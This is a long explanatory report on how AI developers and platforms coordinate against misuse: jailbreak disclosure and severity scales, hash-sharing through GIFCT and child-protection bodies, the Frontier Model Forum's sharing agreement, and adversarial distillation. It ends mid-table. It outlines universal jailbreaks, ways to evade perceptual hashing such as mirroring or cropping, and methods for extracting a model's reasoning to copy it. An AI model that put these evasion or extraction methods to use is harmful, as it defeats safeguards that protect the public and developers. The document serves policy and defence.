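# When AI developers should coordinate on safety and when they should differ

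## Sharing information, agreeing on rules and acting alike

Companies that build large AI models try to prevent people from using them for harm, and since about 2023 some have done part of that work together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) sell rival products to largely the same public, so they face largely the same criminals. Someone banned by one company can often open an account at another within minutes. The developers can share what they know about such people, agree on how to respond, or each handle the problem alone. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

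A shared misuse threat is a person, group or technique that threatens several developers' models. A gang committing fraud might use one company's chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a victim's bank and another's to imitate a relative's voice. An offender seeking child abuse imagery might try one image generator after another until one produces it. An intruder planning a cyberattack might ask one model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and another to write the program that exploits it, so that neither developer sees the whole plan.

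These threats differ enough that a form of cooperation that works well against abusive images may work badly against the other two. An abusive image has no legitimate use, and a computer can recognise a copy of it. A fraudulent message may look exactly like a real letter from a bank. The hospital's own security staff also ask models to find flaws in its software, so people in the field call this ability dual-use.

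A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a model. In July 2026 Anthropic described its safeguards against the use of its model Claude Fable 5 in cyberattacks. Safety training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems running alongside the model, detect and block such requests. Access controls limit who can use which abilities, and offline monitoring checks for misuse after it happens. Developers also ban accounts.

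Most of this works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. The developer can't then ban users, add a filter or recall the copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. People who misuse AI will still have the capabilities of open-weight models, whatever the companies with closed models agree to.

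A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work only on a single narrow topic, while those called universal work consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. It also cites reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

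### Four things developers can have in common

Cooperation on safety can mean anything from a phone call to a binding pact. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, exchange of research methods, pooled computing power, technical standards and agreed pauses in development. It helps to sort these by what the developers end up having in common:

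- facts about threats: who is attacking, and how
- tools and tests: a filter, a scale for rating attacks, a benchmark
- minimum rules: a level of protection that every developer meets and any may exceed
- decisions: what to refuse, whom to ban, which model to release and when

Roughly speaking, a developer gives up more of its own judgement with each step down the list. A single jailbreak shows how much.

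The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. In spring 2025 it handled a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports that five of the companies were told on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, on 8 April. The Center published its notice on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' warning and X had 17.

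The companies received information that each could use to fix a vulnerability its own staff might not have found, but each was free to disagree about whether there was a vulnerability. DeepSeek disagreed, at least in part, replying that it considered this a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The notice lists DeepSeek's service among those affected, although DeepSeek's own entry further down has the status "Not Affected".

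Such information isn't always shared so freely. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for some jailbreaks, but mostly only if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell another company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. Developers can also warn each other directly, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to do so.

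Even if all eight companies accept the report, they still have to work out how serious the jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that developers grade jailbreaks by private rubrics that don't match, so one company can treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another considers it minor. A common scale would help, and Anthropic has drafted one with industry partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. The sum of these scores sets a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower.

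A jailbreak's severity score depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. Getting a model to find it today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (reported in Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

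A company that adopts a common scale can no longer grade its own failures leniently, but it also can't easily use a better scale, and every company that uses the common scale shares its gaps. Anthropic's draft may have such a gap, because none of its four scores counts how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. In the 2025 case, the CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreak as low in severity on its own but saw added risk because so many systems shared the weakness.

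Running the same test on different developers' models mostly shows how much their safeguards differ, but it can also give developers a reason to make them more alike. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of one set of attacks on 54 models. For two models released in November 2026, it puts the chance of breaking the safeguards on chemical weapons within one attempt at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a developer that wants a high rank has a reason to move towards whatever balance the scoring favours.

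A minimum rule goes further, because it requires companies to act. For example, every developer might have to fix any jailbreak above a certain severity within a week. The benefit comes from the developers that would otherwise have done least. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave heads, ran the same tests on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. A misuser could therefore have chosen one of the two weaker models, though all four companies have since released newer models. FAR.AI proposed a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" made up entirely of defences that some developers already run.

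How much judgement such a rule takes away depends on whether it requires a result or a method. If the rule is that a certain class of jailbreak must fail, each developer can choose how to achieve that, but if it requires a particular filter, every developer must use that filter, including any developer that has a better method.

Finally, the eight companies could decide together what to do. They could all refuse a whole category of requests until they had fixed the jailbreak, ban the same users, or hold back their next models. Felstead describes a scheme in which a developer tells its rivals when a model fails a safety threshold, and all of them stop developing that type of model until the risk is under control. A misuser then can't switch to another participant's model, which sharing information alone can't guarantee. But each company gives up a decision it would normally make for itself.

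Reasonable companies can disagree about which requests to block. Anthropic blocks requests to write exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in, even though professional security testers need them every day. It says it expects to do so until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. A rival that had already verified its customers could sensibly allow these requests. If both companies had to follow one agreed rule, any mistake in it would affect both.

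### Coordination and uniformity

Coordination means that developers exchange information or agree on conduct. A uniform response means that every developer has the same safeguard or makes the same decision, for whatever reason. One doesn't imply the other, though people often talk as if it did. The DeepSeek reply already shows this, and Felstead makes the same point about products, saying that companies that collaborate on safety would still compete on their own strengths.

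The developers' safety policies show both coordination and independence. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has published its own framework, and each one names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum describes setting thresholds for cyber risks as a hard problem. Members also share information about defences. The Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls they use or study and the known limits of each. A company can learn from the report without promising to adopt any of these controls.

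Developers can also end up alike without any agreement, for example by imitating each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates the first safety frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published one and the research organisation METR published an introduction to the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy.

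Law can also lead developers to act alike. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union drew near. METR (2025) released a model framework that anyone may copy, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on a Californian transparency law. METR warns that it does not consider this framework state of the art. The developers' frameworks also follow a set of public commitments, so it would be hard to say how much of their similarity comes from copying, from those commitments or from law.

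Developers can also act alike without coordinating if they share a supplier. Suppose five developers separately buy the same filter from one vendor, without talking to each other. An attacker who gets through the filter at one company may well be able to get through at all five. Their settings could differ, which would help somewhat. Anthropic, for instance, can adjust its classifiers' "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks out of caution, and it chose a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Companies that buy the same filter could likewise choose different settings.

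The case is different if the vendor uses attacks on one customer to update the filter for the others, because information about threats then passes between the developers through the vendor. It seems right to call that coordination, even if the developers never communicate directly. It would also be coordination if the five had promised one another to buy the filter, since coordination depends on what passes between companies. The promise would not change whether their safeguards fail together, because that depends on how similar the safeguards are, and the software would be identical either way.

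Copying a rival's published policy is the other case that is hard to classify. Suppose one developer posts its rules on weapons questions and a competitor adopts them word for word. Information has passed from one to the other, but this is imitation, because the first company published its rules to everyone and asked for nothing in return, and the second can drop them at any time without breaking a promise. It would be closer to coordination if the first company had announced that it would keep its rules only as long as others followed, and the others had then done so. Companies with identical rules may also act differently. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and two companies could apply the same vague sentence in opposite ways.

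### Who is involved

The developers make most of the decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, identifies good practice, supports research and shares information among its members. The older Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism keeps a database that online platforms use to recognise copies of terrorist material. The CERT Coordination Center passes on reports from outside researchers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body is modelled on the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. Governments write the laws that make some safeguards compulsory.

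Antitrust law, known in Europe as competition law, restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition. The main US statute is the Sherman Act. An agreement to hold back a model carries much more legal risk than a warning about an attack. Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law can deter companies even from cooperation that would survive a legal challenge.

Threats and forms of cooperation vary too much for a general answer to whether developers should work together. It is more useful to ask when coordination improves safety, given the threat and which of four things developers would coordinate on: facts, tools and tests, minimum rules, or decisions.

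## How companies share digital fingerprints of banned content

Online platforms have shared information about misuse since well before AI chatbots were available, mainly by exchanging hashes. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. In most countries, a company that found an image of child abuse would commit a crime by sending it to competitors, but it can send them the hash so they can check whether anyone has uploaded the same image to their services. Google, Meta and Microsoft both run large platforms and build AI models, so some AI developers have years of experience with this.

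### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash finds exact copies. The function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always produces the same bits, and for practical purposes two different files never do. But if someone changes one pixel of an image, about half of the bits change, as many as would differ between two unrelated files. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) describes such hashes as high in precision, because a match is almost certainly right, and low in recall, because they miss altered copies.

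A perceptual hash finds near copies, because similar images get similar hashes. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced that the company was publicly releasing one called PDQ. Roughly speaking, PDQ shrinks an image to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, which discards colour and fine detail. It then measures the strength of 256 wave patterns in the grid, from broad gradients to finer stripes. The hash has one bit for each pattern, which is 1 if the pattern is stronger than the median and 0 otherwise. Resizing an image or saving it at lower quality hardly affects these patterns, so most of the bits stay the same.

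To compare two images, a computer counts the bits that differ between their 256-bit fingerprints, a number called the Hamming distance. Suppose the fingerprint of a known image begins 1011 0010 1100 0101 and that of a new upload begins 1011 0110 1100 0001. These differ in the sixth and fourteenth places. If the other 240 bits contain 16 more differences, the distance is 18. PDQ's documentation recommends treating two images as a match at 31 or fewer, so this upload counts as a match.

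Hamming distance counts the bits that differ between two hashes but ignores where the differences fall. *Beyond Hamming Distance Exploring Spatial Encoding in Perceptual Hashes* (McKeown, 2025) gives two pairs of 16-bit strings, each with a Hamming distance of 8, in which the differences are bunched at the start of one pair and scattered across the other. Most systems discard this information about position.

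How well the method works depends on how someone has altered the copy. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested PDQ and five other perceptual hashes on a million photographs from Flickr. They compared each photograph with about 50 others picked at random, and compared 250,000 of the photographs with altered copies. The table converts their average distances for PDQ into bits and shows whether a copy at each distance would match at three thresholds.

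| Compared with the original | Average distance in bits | Match at 10? | Match at 31? | Match at 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved at 30% quality | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Enlarged by half | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| Shrunk to a thumbnail | 18 | no | yes | yes |
| Watermark added | 26 | no | yes | yes |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 | no | no | yes |
| Black border added | 101 | no | no | no |
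| Mirrored | 127 | no | no | no |
| Unrelated photograph | 128 | no | no | no |

A company that set its threshold at 10 would miss most thumbnails and watermarked copies. At 31 it would find most of them, though distances vary a lot between images and it would still miss a fair number of watermarked copies. It would need a threshold of about 90 to find cropped copies, and at that level false matches become a serious problem.

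The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. If these differences followed a bell curve, only about two in a million unrelated pairs would differ by 90 bits or less. But a platform compares each upload with a whole list, and if the list held 330,000 images, an innocent photograph would have roughly an even chance of matching at least one.

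By the same calculation, a chance match at 31 bits is practically impossible, since 31 is almost twelve standard deviations below the average. But real pictures don't quite follow the curve. The closest pair of supposedly unrelated photographs in the test differed in only 10 bits. They may have been two shots of the same scene, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates. Images with little detail also produce unreliable hashes, so PDQ calculates a quality score for each image, and its documentation recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less.

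Mirroring an image is the easiest way to evade PDQ, and it works on every platform that relies on PDQ alone. A platform can respond by also hashing the mirror image of each upload. Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier research that altered more than a million images to avoid detection. For every hashing method tested, a threshold loose enough to catch the altered images would have produced too many false matches.

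### How a poster passes through GIFCT's database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its database holds hashes of both kinds. Suppose a moderator at a video platform finds an Islamic State recruitment poster. The platform removes it under its own rules and calculates a hash from the raw file. The hash goes into the database without the name of the platform or the user who uploaded the poster.

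The platform first has to decide whether the poster fits GIFCT's taxonomy, which sets criteria for what may go into the database based on who produced the material and what kind of material it is. GIFCT has no list of terrorist groups of its own and relies mainly on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State. The platform labels the poster with the group and a type of behaviour, in this case "recruitment and instruction". If the material were a film of an attack for which GIFCT had activated its crisis protocol, the platform would also label it with the name of the attack.

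Later, a file-storage company checks its users' files against the database and finds a match. The match doesn't trigger any automatic action, so the company looks at the file and applies its own terms of service. It might delete a copy from a folder of propaganda but leave another in a historian's archive. It can also record whether it agrees with the label and with the poster's inclusion, where other members can see it. The platform that submitted the hash can withdraw it, for instance because another member disagreed.

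In principle, companies share fingerprints but each decides for itself what to remove. A small company with few moderators may be tempted to delete every match without reviewing it, which would leave the decision to the company that shared the fingerprint.

The taxonomy at first covered images and videos from groups on the UN list. GIFCT added attackers' footage of their own violence in 2019, and manifestos and branded publications after a review in 2021. By the end of 2024, according to GIFCT (2025), the database covered about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts. It held about 2.3 million hashes, presumably because members hash slightly different versions of the same item and use several algorithms.

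GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) counted 390,000 items a year earlier, so the database grew by about 18,000. But GIFCT gives the growth as 38,000, which would fit a starting count of 370,000, the figure Thorley reported in March 2023.

GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. Its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven that joined the following year, including Anthropic and TikTok. Members can use the database but don't have to. Twenty-four services had connected to it or were in the process of connecting at the end of 2024.

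There is little evidence that the entries are correct. By the end of 2023, about 45,000 hashes, or 2% of the total, had feedback beyond the original submission. Members disagreed about the labels on 5% of these, and about whether the item belonged in the database on less than 0.01%, or fewer than five hashes. Members choose which hashes to comment on, so these rates may not be representative of the other 98%. A year later, the share with feedback was still about 2%.

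A random sample would be better evidence, and Thorley mentions that GIFCT carried out its first sampling review in 2022. Such reviews are hard to do because GIFCT holds only hashes, and privacy law requires the members that hold the original files to delete them after a while. In 2024, researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, examined the inclusion criteria, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes their recommendations as ways to make the database more transparent and accurate.

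Accuracy matters more for some labels than for others. About three quarters of the hashes with a behavioural label are labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, and whether a clip glorifies an attack or documents it can depend on the page where it appears. Outsiders can't check whether the labels are accurate because GIFCT gives governments and researchers no access to the database. This secrecy is part of what critics mean by a "content cartel".

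Hashes may also be less private than they look. GIFCT says publicly that nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash, but Thorley wrote of indications that AI systems could partly reverse some hashing algorithms.

### The child-protection systems

Hashing suits child abuse imagery better than terrorist propaganda because no context makes child abuse imagery acceptable. The institutions that combat it are also older. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* points out that work against other online harms has benefited from decades of legal frameworks and investment. It adds that terrorist material is harder to collect because terrorist groups release it irregularly and through channels they control.

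Companies need both an algorithm for making hashes and a list of hashes to compare them with. The most common algorithm is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft introduced in 2009. The Tech Coalition, an industry group of 60 companies that work against child sexual exploitation online, surveys its members every year. In its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 of the 57 companies that answered said they used PhotoDNA, 21 used a hash from the non-profit Thorn and 13 used PDQ. Microsoft controls access to PhotoDNA, so McKeown and Buchanan had to leave it out of their test, and outsiders have had little chance to measure its error rates.

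The hash lists come mainly from hotlines. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives companies' reports of abuse imagery and keeps hashes of what it finds. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, does similar work, and 22 Tech Coalition members use its list. According to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, the IWF assessed 451,210 reports during the year, of which 311,610 contained or led to abuse material. Its analysts added 317,101 images and videos to the list.

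Nearly a third of the reports led to nothing that belonged on a list, which is a good reason to have someone look at an image before it is added. According to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, a separate team of five, who answer to a different director, check the analysts' work for accuracy and consistency. GIFCT relies on the company that submits an item to judge whether it belongs.

A company can't use a list of hashes if its own algorithm produces a different kind. Google and Meta, for example, use different hashes for video, and neither kind can be converted into the other without the original file. NCMEC has the files, so the Tech Coalition, NCMEC, Google, Meta and Thorn set up a project to hash them again in the formats companies use. The project processed 435,000 videos in 2025 and has processed more than 784,000 since it began.

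StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, is for adults who fear that someone will post intimate images of them without consent. The person selects an image on their own phone or computer, which calculates the hash, and only the hash goes to StopNCII and the participating platforms. This spares victims from showing the picture to a stranger, but it means that nobody has checked what the hash represents. Someone could submit the hash of a politician's official portrait, so platforms need to look at a match before removing anything.

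Companies use Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme that began in 2023, to share signals about files and also about people, such as the account name of someone who has been approaching children. One case began when the police asked Meta for help with a man who was sharing abuse material and seemed to be paying for access to children. Meta passed what it knew to the other companies through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, then found 18 accounts with links to suspected sales or purchases of such material and closed them. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Meta couldn't see the payments, and they would have looked much like any others to Block.

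Most Lantern signals are more routine. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals from that year, 96% of them web addresses or hashes. Only 6,941 contained account information. Companies reported that the signals led them to act against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. These figures exclude any action already taken by the company that shared the signal, and they are minimums because reporting is voluntary.

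From its launch to the end of 2025, Lantern contributed to action against 164,575 accounts. Roughly four fifths of that total came before 2025, even though companies shared almost half of all signals in 2025. The Tech Coalition acknowledges a decline in account signals and wants to reverse it. It also warns that companies are still changing how they count, so the fall in account actions doesn't prove that Lantern has become less useful.

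Account signals carry risks that image hashes don't. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, notes that a signal can include someone's name, date of birth or contact details. If the signal is wrong, several companies may investigate an innocent person. Lantern's rules therefore allow participants to share only information that is necessary and proportionate, and require them to find a violation of their own policies before they act. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but can't send them.

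AI developers have joined these bodies one by one. Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among the 35 companies now in Lantern. OpenAI also sits on the Tech Coalition's board with Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the image-generator company Stability AI became members of the coalition in 2025.

Nobody can tell what share of banned material these systems detect, because nobody knows how much exists. INHOPE's *Annual Report* says that its network of 57 hotlines exchanged more than 4.7 million suspected records of child abuse material in 2025, but that figure also includes only material that someone found. Some gaps in detection are known. Thirteen Tech Coalition members had no way of matching videos in 2025, down from 17 the year before, and Thorley named audio as a gap in GIFCT's database.

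### What carries over to generative AI

Sharing hashes only helps companies detect items that someone has already found. An image generator can produce a new picture every time, even from the same prompt, because its process is partly random. Two such pictures may show the same scene and still have PDQ hashes that differ as much as those of two unrelated photographs. When a user generates a new abusive image, its hash can't be on any list yet.

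Text is even harder to match. GIFCT hashes the text of PDFs, which helps find edited copies of an attacker's manifesto, but a chatbot can word the same bomb-making instructions in many different ways. For the same reason, a hash of a jailbreak would catch people who paste it, but not if they rephrase it.

Developers can still use hashes to find existing abuse images in their data before training. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory used PhotoDNA and other methods to search LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images that developers had used to train image generators. Child-protection organisations confirmed more than a thousand abuse images. Removing such images keeps a model from learning from them, but a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may still be able to combine the two.

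Developers can also check what users upload. When someone asks a model to alter a photograph, the developer can compare the photograph with the NCMEC and IWF lists, as a social network would. Once somebody has found and hashed a generated image, other companies can recognise copies of it as easily as copies of any photograph. Hashing can therefore slow the spread of AI-generated abuse imagery, though it can't stop anyone from making it.

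To detect new material, companies use classifiers, which learn from examples and so don't need an earlier copy of the same item. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* orders the methods by what they match, from files with the same bits, to images that look alike, to images with the same meaning. Methods nearer the meaning end recognise more variants but match less strictly and need more computing power. The number of Tech Coalition members using classifiers for images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, and for video from 4 to 32.

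The drawback of classifiers is false alarms. Suppose ten out of a million uploads show abuse, and a classifier catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless uploads. Reviewers then have to go through about a thousand false alarms to find nine real cases. A hash match is much stronger evidence, because someone has usually already looked at the original image and judged it illegal. With a classifier's alert, the reviewer may be the first person to judge the image.

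Companies can share classifiers too, although building one takes far more work than adding a hash to a list. The Tech Coalition and one of its members in the Asia-Pacific region built a classifier to detect signs of grooming in Korean conversations, because most such tools work only in English. They labeled more than 4 million lines of text from 50,000 English conversations and used another member's models to translate them into Korean. The classifier is still in internal testing, and the Tech Coalition reports promising early results but difficulty capturing cultural nuances.

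AI developers in the Tech Coalition have also agreed on a standard form for reporting AI-generated abuse imagery to NCMEC, with space for both the prompt and the output. A separate form covers images that a developer's own testers produce while trying to break a model's safeguards, so that police don't look for a suspect.

Lantern also accepts prompts as signals, but by the end of 2025 AI developers had contributed little of its information about AI. Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse material that year, up from 327 in 2024. All of them came from social media companies and were web addresses, most commonly for services that digitally undress people in photographs. The Tech Coalition said it would set up a group in 2026 where participants that offer AI services would work out what they could usefully share.

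## What AI developers tell one another about attacks

A developer that wants to warn its rivals about a jailbreak has to describe how it works, because a hash of the jailbreak's text stops matching once someone rewords it. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta are now members. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak doesn't have to tell anyone.

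### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities: weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data
- threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it
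- capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks

Capabilities are probably the most awkward of these to share. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June that Anthropic's model Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had already published that result. If a developer told its rivals about such a result before release, those rivals could check their own models for the same ability but would also learn how far behind they were.

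Suppose a tester at Anthropic finds a jailbreak that gets models to give advice on chemical weapons. Anthropic can choose to share it in confidence with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. Researchers at Google DeepMind can then try it on Gemini, add it to their tests and train a filter to catch it. They can't use it to make Gemini better at chemistry, because the members' agreement allows only nine uses, all tied to safety or security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists these uses, which include threat detection, model evaluations and safety research.

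The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the route's implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since published the permitted uses, but its public accounts don't explain whether its staff check each report, how quickly a warning must be passed on, or whether a sender can withhold it from a particular rival.

The agreement is deliberately limited to risks to national security and public safety. Most fraud and harassment fall outside it, and child abuse imagery is handled through separate channels. The Forum reasons that a narrow scope brings together the teams that can fix a problem and spares them large numbers of reports they can't use.

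The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing them. In May 2026 it called the first year's results promising and said they included concrete improvements at member companies. Meserole added little in his testimony a month later and referred the subcommittee to the February update for details.

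None of these descriptions includes a count, so the Forum's members might exchange ten jailbreaks a year or ten thousand. The Tech Coalition, by contrast, publishes how many signals pass through Lantern and how many accounts companies act against. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much Forum members use their channel.

Some indirect evidence suggests that membership isn't enough to protect a model. FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of two models in July 2026. One was Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, which isn't a member, but the other was Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, which had signed the agreement 16 months earlier. FAR.AI may have used attacks that nobody had shared, or Google may have known of them and not yet defended against them.

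### Techniques or people?

A warning about a jailbreak doesn't help a developer recognise the person using it. It is less clear whether members can also tell one another who is misusing their models, but the agreement seems to allow them to share information about people and groups. The Forum gives "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share about threats, and the permitted uses include "threat actor profiling".

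Developers can share information about a threat actor without passing on a customer's name, because security researchers often know the actor only by a nickname, its habits and some technical traces, such as the internet addresses it uses. Everything the Forum has reported members sharing is about flaws, techniques or procedures. Its slides for a government workshop in May 2026 dropped threat actors from its examples, but a brief published two days earlier included them, and the slides may have left them out only to be shorter. There is no public evidence that members have used the agreement to identify a customer to one another.

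The agreement's definition of a threat excludes many misusers because they don't manipulate the model. It covers someone who uses a jailbreak to get help with a pathogen, but not a scammer with an ordinary account who asks for a polite letter posing as a bank's and sends it to a hundred pensioners. If one developer bans the scammer, the agreement as described gives it no obvious way to warn the next one he tries.

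Developers could set up a program like Lantern for such cases, but the evidence would often be weaker than an abusive image. Suppose one developer mistakenly bans a vaccine researcher because her questions look like preparation for an attack. If the others act on its warning without checking, she loses access to every leading model. Lantern requires companies to find a violation of their own policies before acting on a warning, but the Forum's public accounts of its agreement don't mention a similar rule.

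### Is copying a model a safety threat?

The best-known use of the channel is against companies that copy models. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Forum calls distillation adversarial when an outsider does it covertly or against the teacher's terms of use.

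The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes several ways to copy a model. The most valuable material for a copier is the model's reasoning, the steps it writes before an answer, which companies usually hide in part. A copier can ask for the steps directly, submit a draft solution for the model to correct, or have the model grade answers and explain each grade. Repeating these requests many times produces a training set.

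A maths teacher might make the same requests, which is why the Forum calls detection a significant technical challenge. The suspicious part is the pattern across many requests and accounts. If a copier divides its requests among several developers, each may see too little of the pattern to notice it, so sharing what they know could help them detect it.

Meserole argues for treating distillation as a security problem because the student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. A foreign developer can catch up faster, and hackers working for its government can then use the model, as can anyone else if the developer releases it openly. He notes that attackers have used DeepSeek, whose developer is accused of distilling American models, to carry out cyberattacks. But attackers use many models, so this doesn't show that distillation gave them anything they would otherwise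 have lacked.

The companies also have an obvious commercial motive. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that people largely see one form of distillation as legitimate as long as the researchers aren't trying to build commercial competitors. By that standard, distillation is wrong when it helps build a competitor, whether or not it is dangerous. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the three companies as joining forces to curb Chinese competitors, and links their accusations to the case for American controls on chip exports. An article in Just Security defends government action because copying weakens the economic basis of America's lead in AI and may also pass capabilities to the Chinese military.

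Distillation seems to be both a commercial problem and a safety problem, in proportions that vary from case to case. If a start-up copied a model's writing style and added excellent safeguards, the original developer would lose sales but the public would be in little danger. If a criminal gang distilled a model's hacking skills for its own use, the developer might lose no sales at all. The Chinese case falls between these two, because the companies are real competitors and several of them release their models' parameters. The safety argument against distillation is much stronger for cyberattack skills than for general reasoning, although the two are hard to separate in practice.

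This matters for the agreement because members may use what they receive only for safety and security. Opening hundreds of accounts under false names to copy a model fits the category of unauthorised access fairly well. It is less clear that the category covers a paying customer who uses his own name but breaks the terms by training a model on the answers. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, which suggests the Forum itself isn't sure where the limits are.

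### Why companies share less than they could

Developers may have cooperated against distillation partly because much of the harm falls on them. When someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, most of the harm falls on other people. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore put less effort into warning rivals about that person than about someone distilling its models.

Companies may share too little information even when they bear all the losses from breaches themselves. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that each spend money to prevent breaches and can share what they learn. Each company spends until another dollar of security would save less than a dollar of expected losses. Information from other companies helps prevent some of the same breaches, so a company that receives it spends less on security.

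Suppose that two companies would each spend $10 million a year if they worked alone. Suppose also that when one shares what it learns, every dollar it spends gives the other 50 cents' worth of protection. The table shows what each would have to spend to stay as well protected as before.

| | Company A spends | Company B spends |
|---|---|---|
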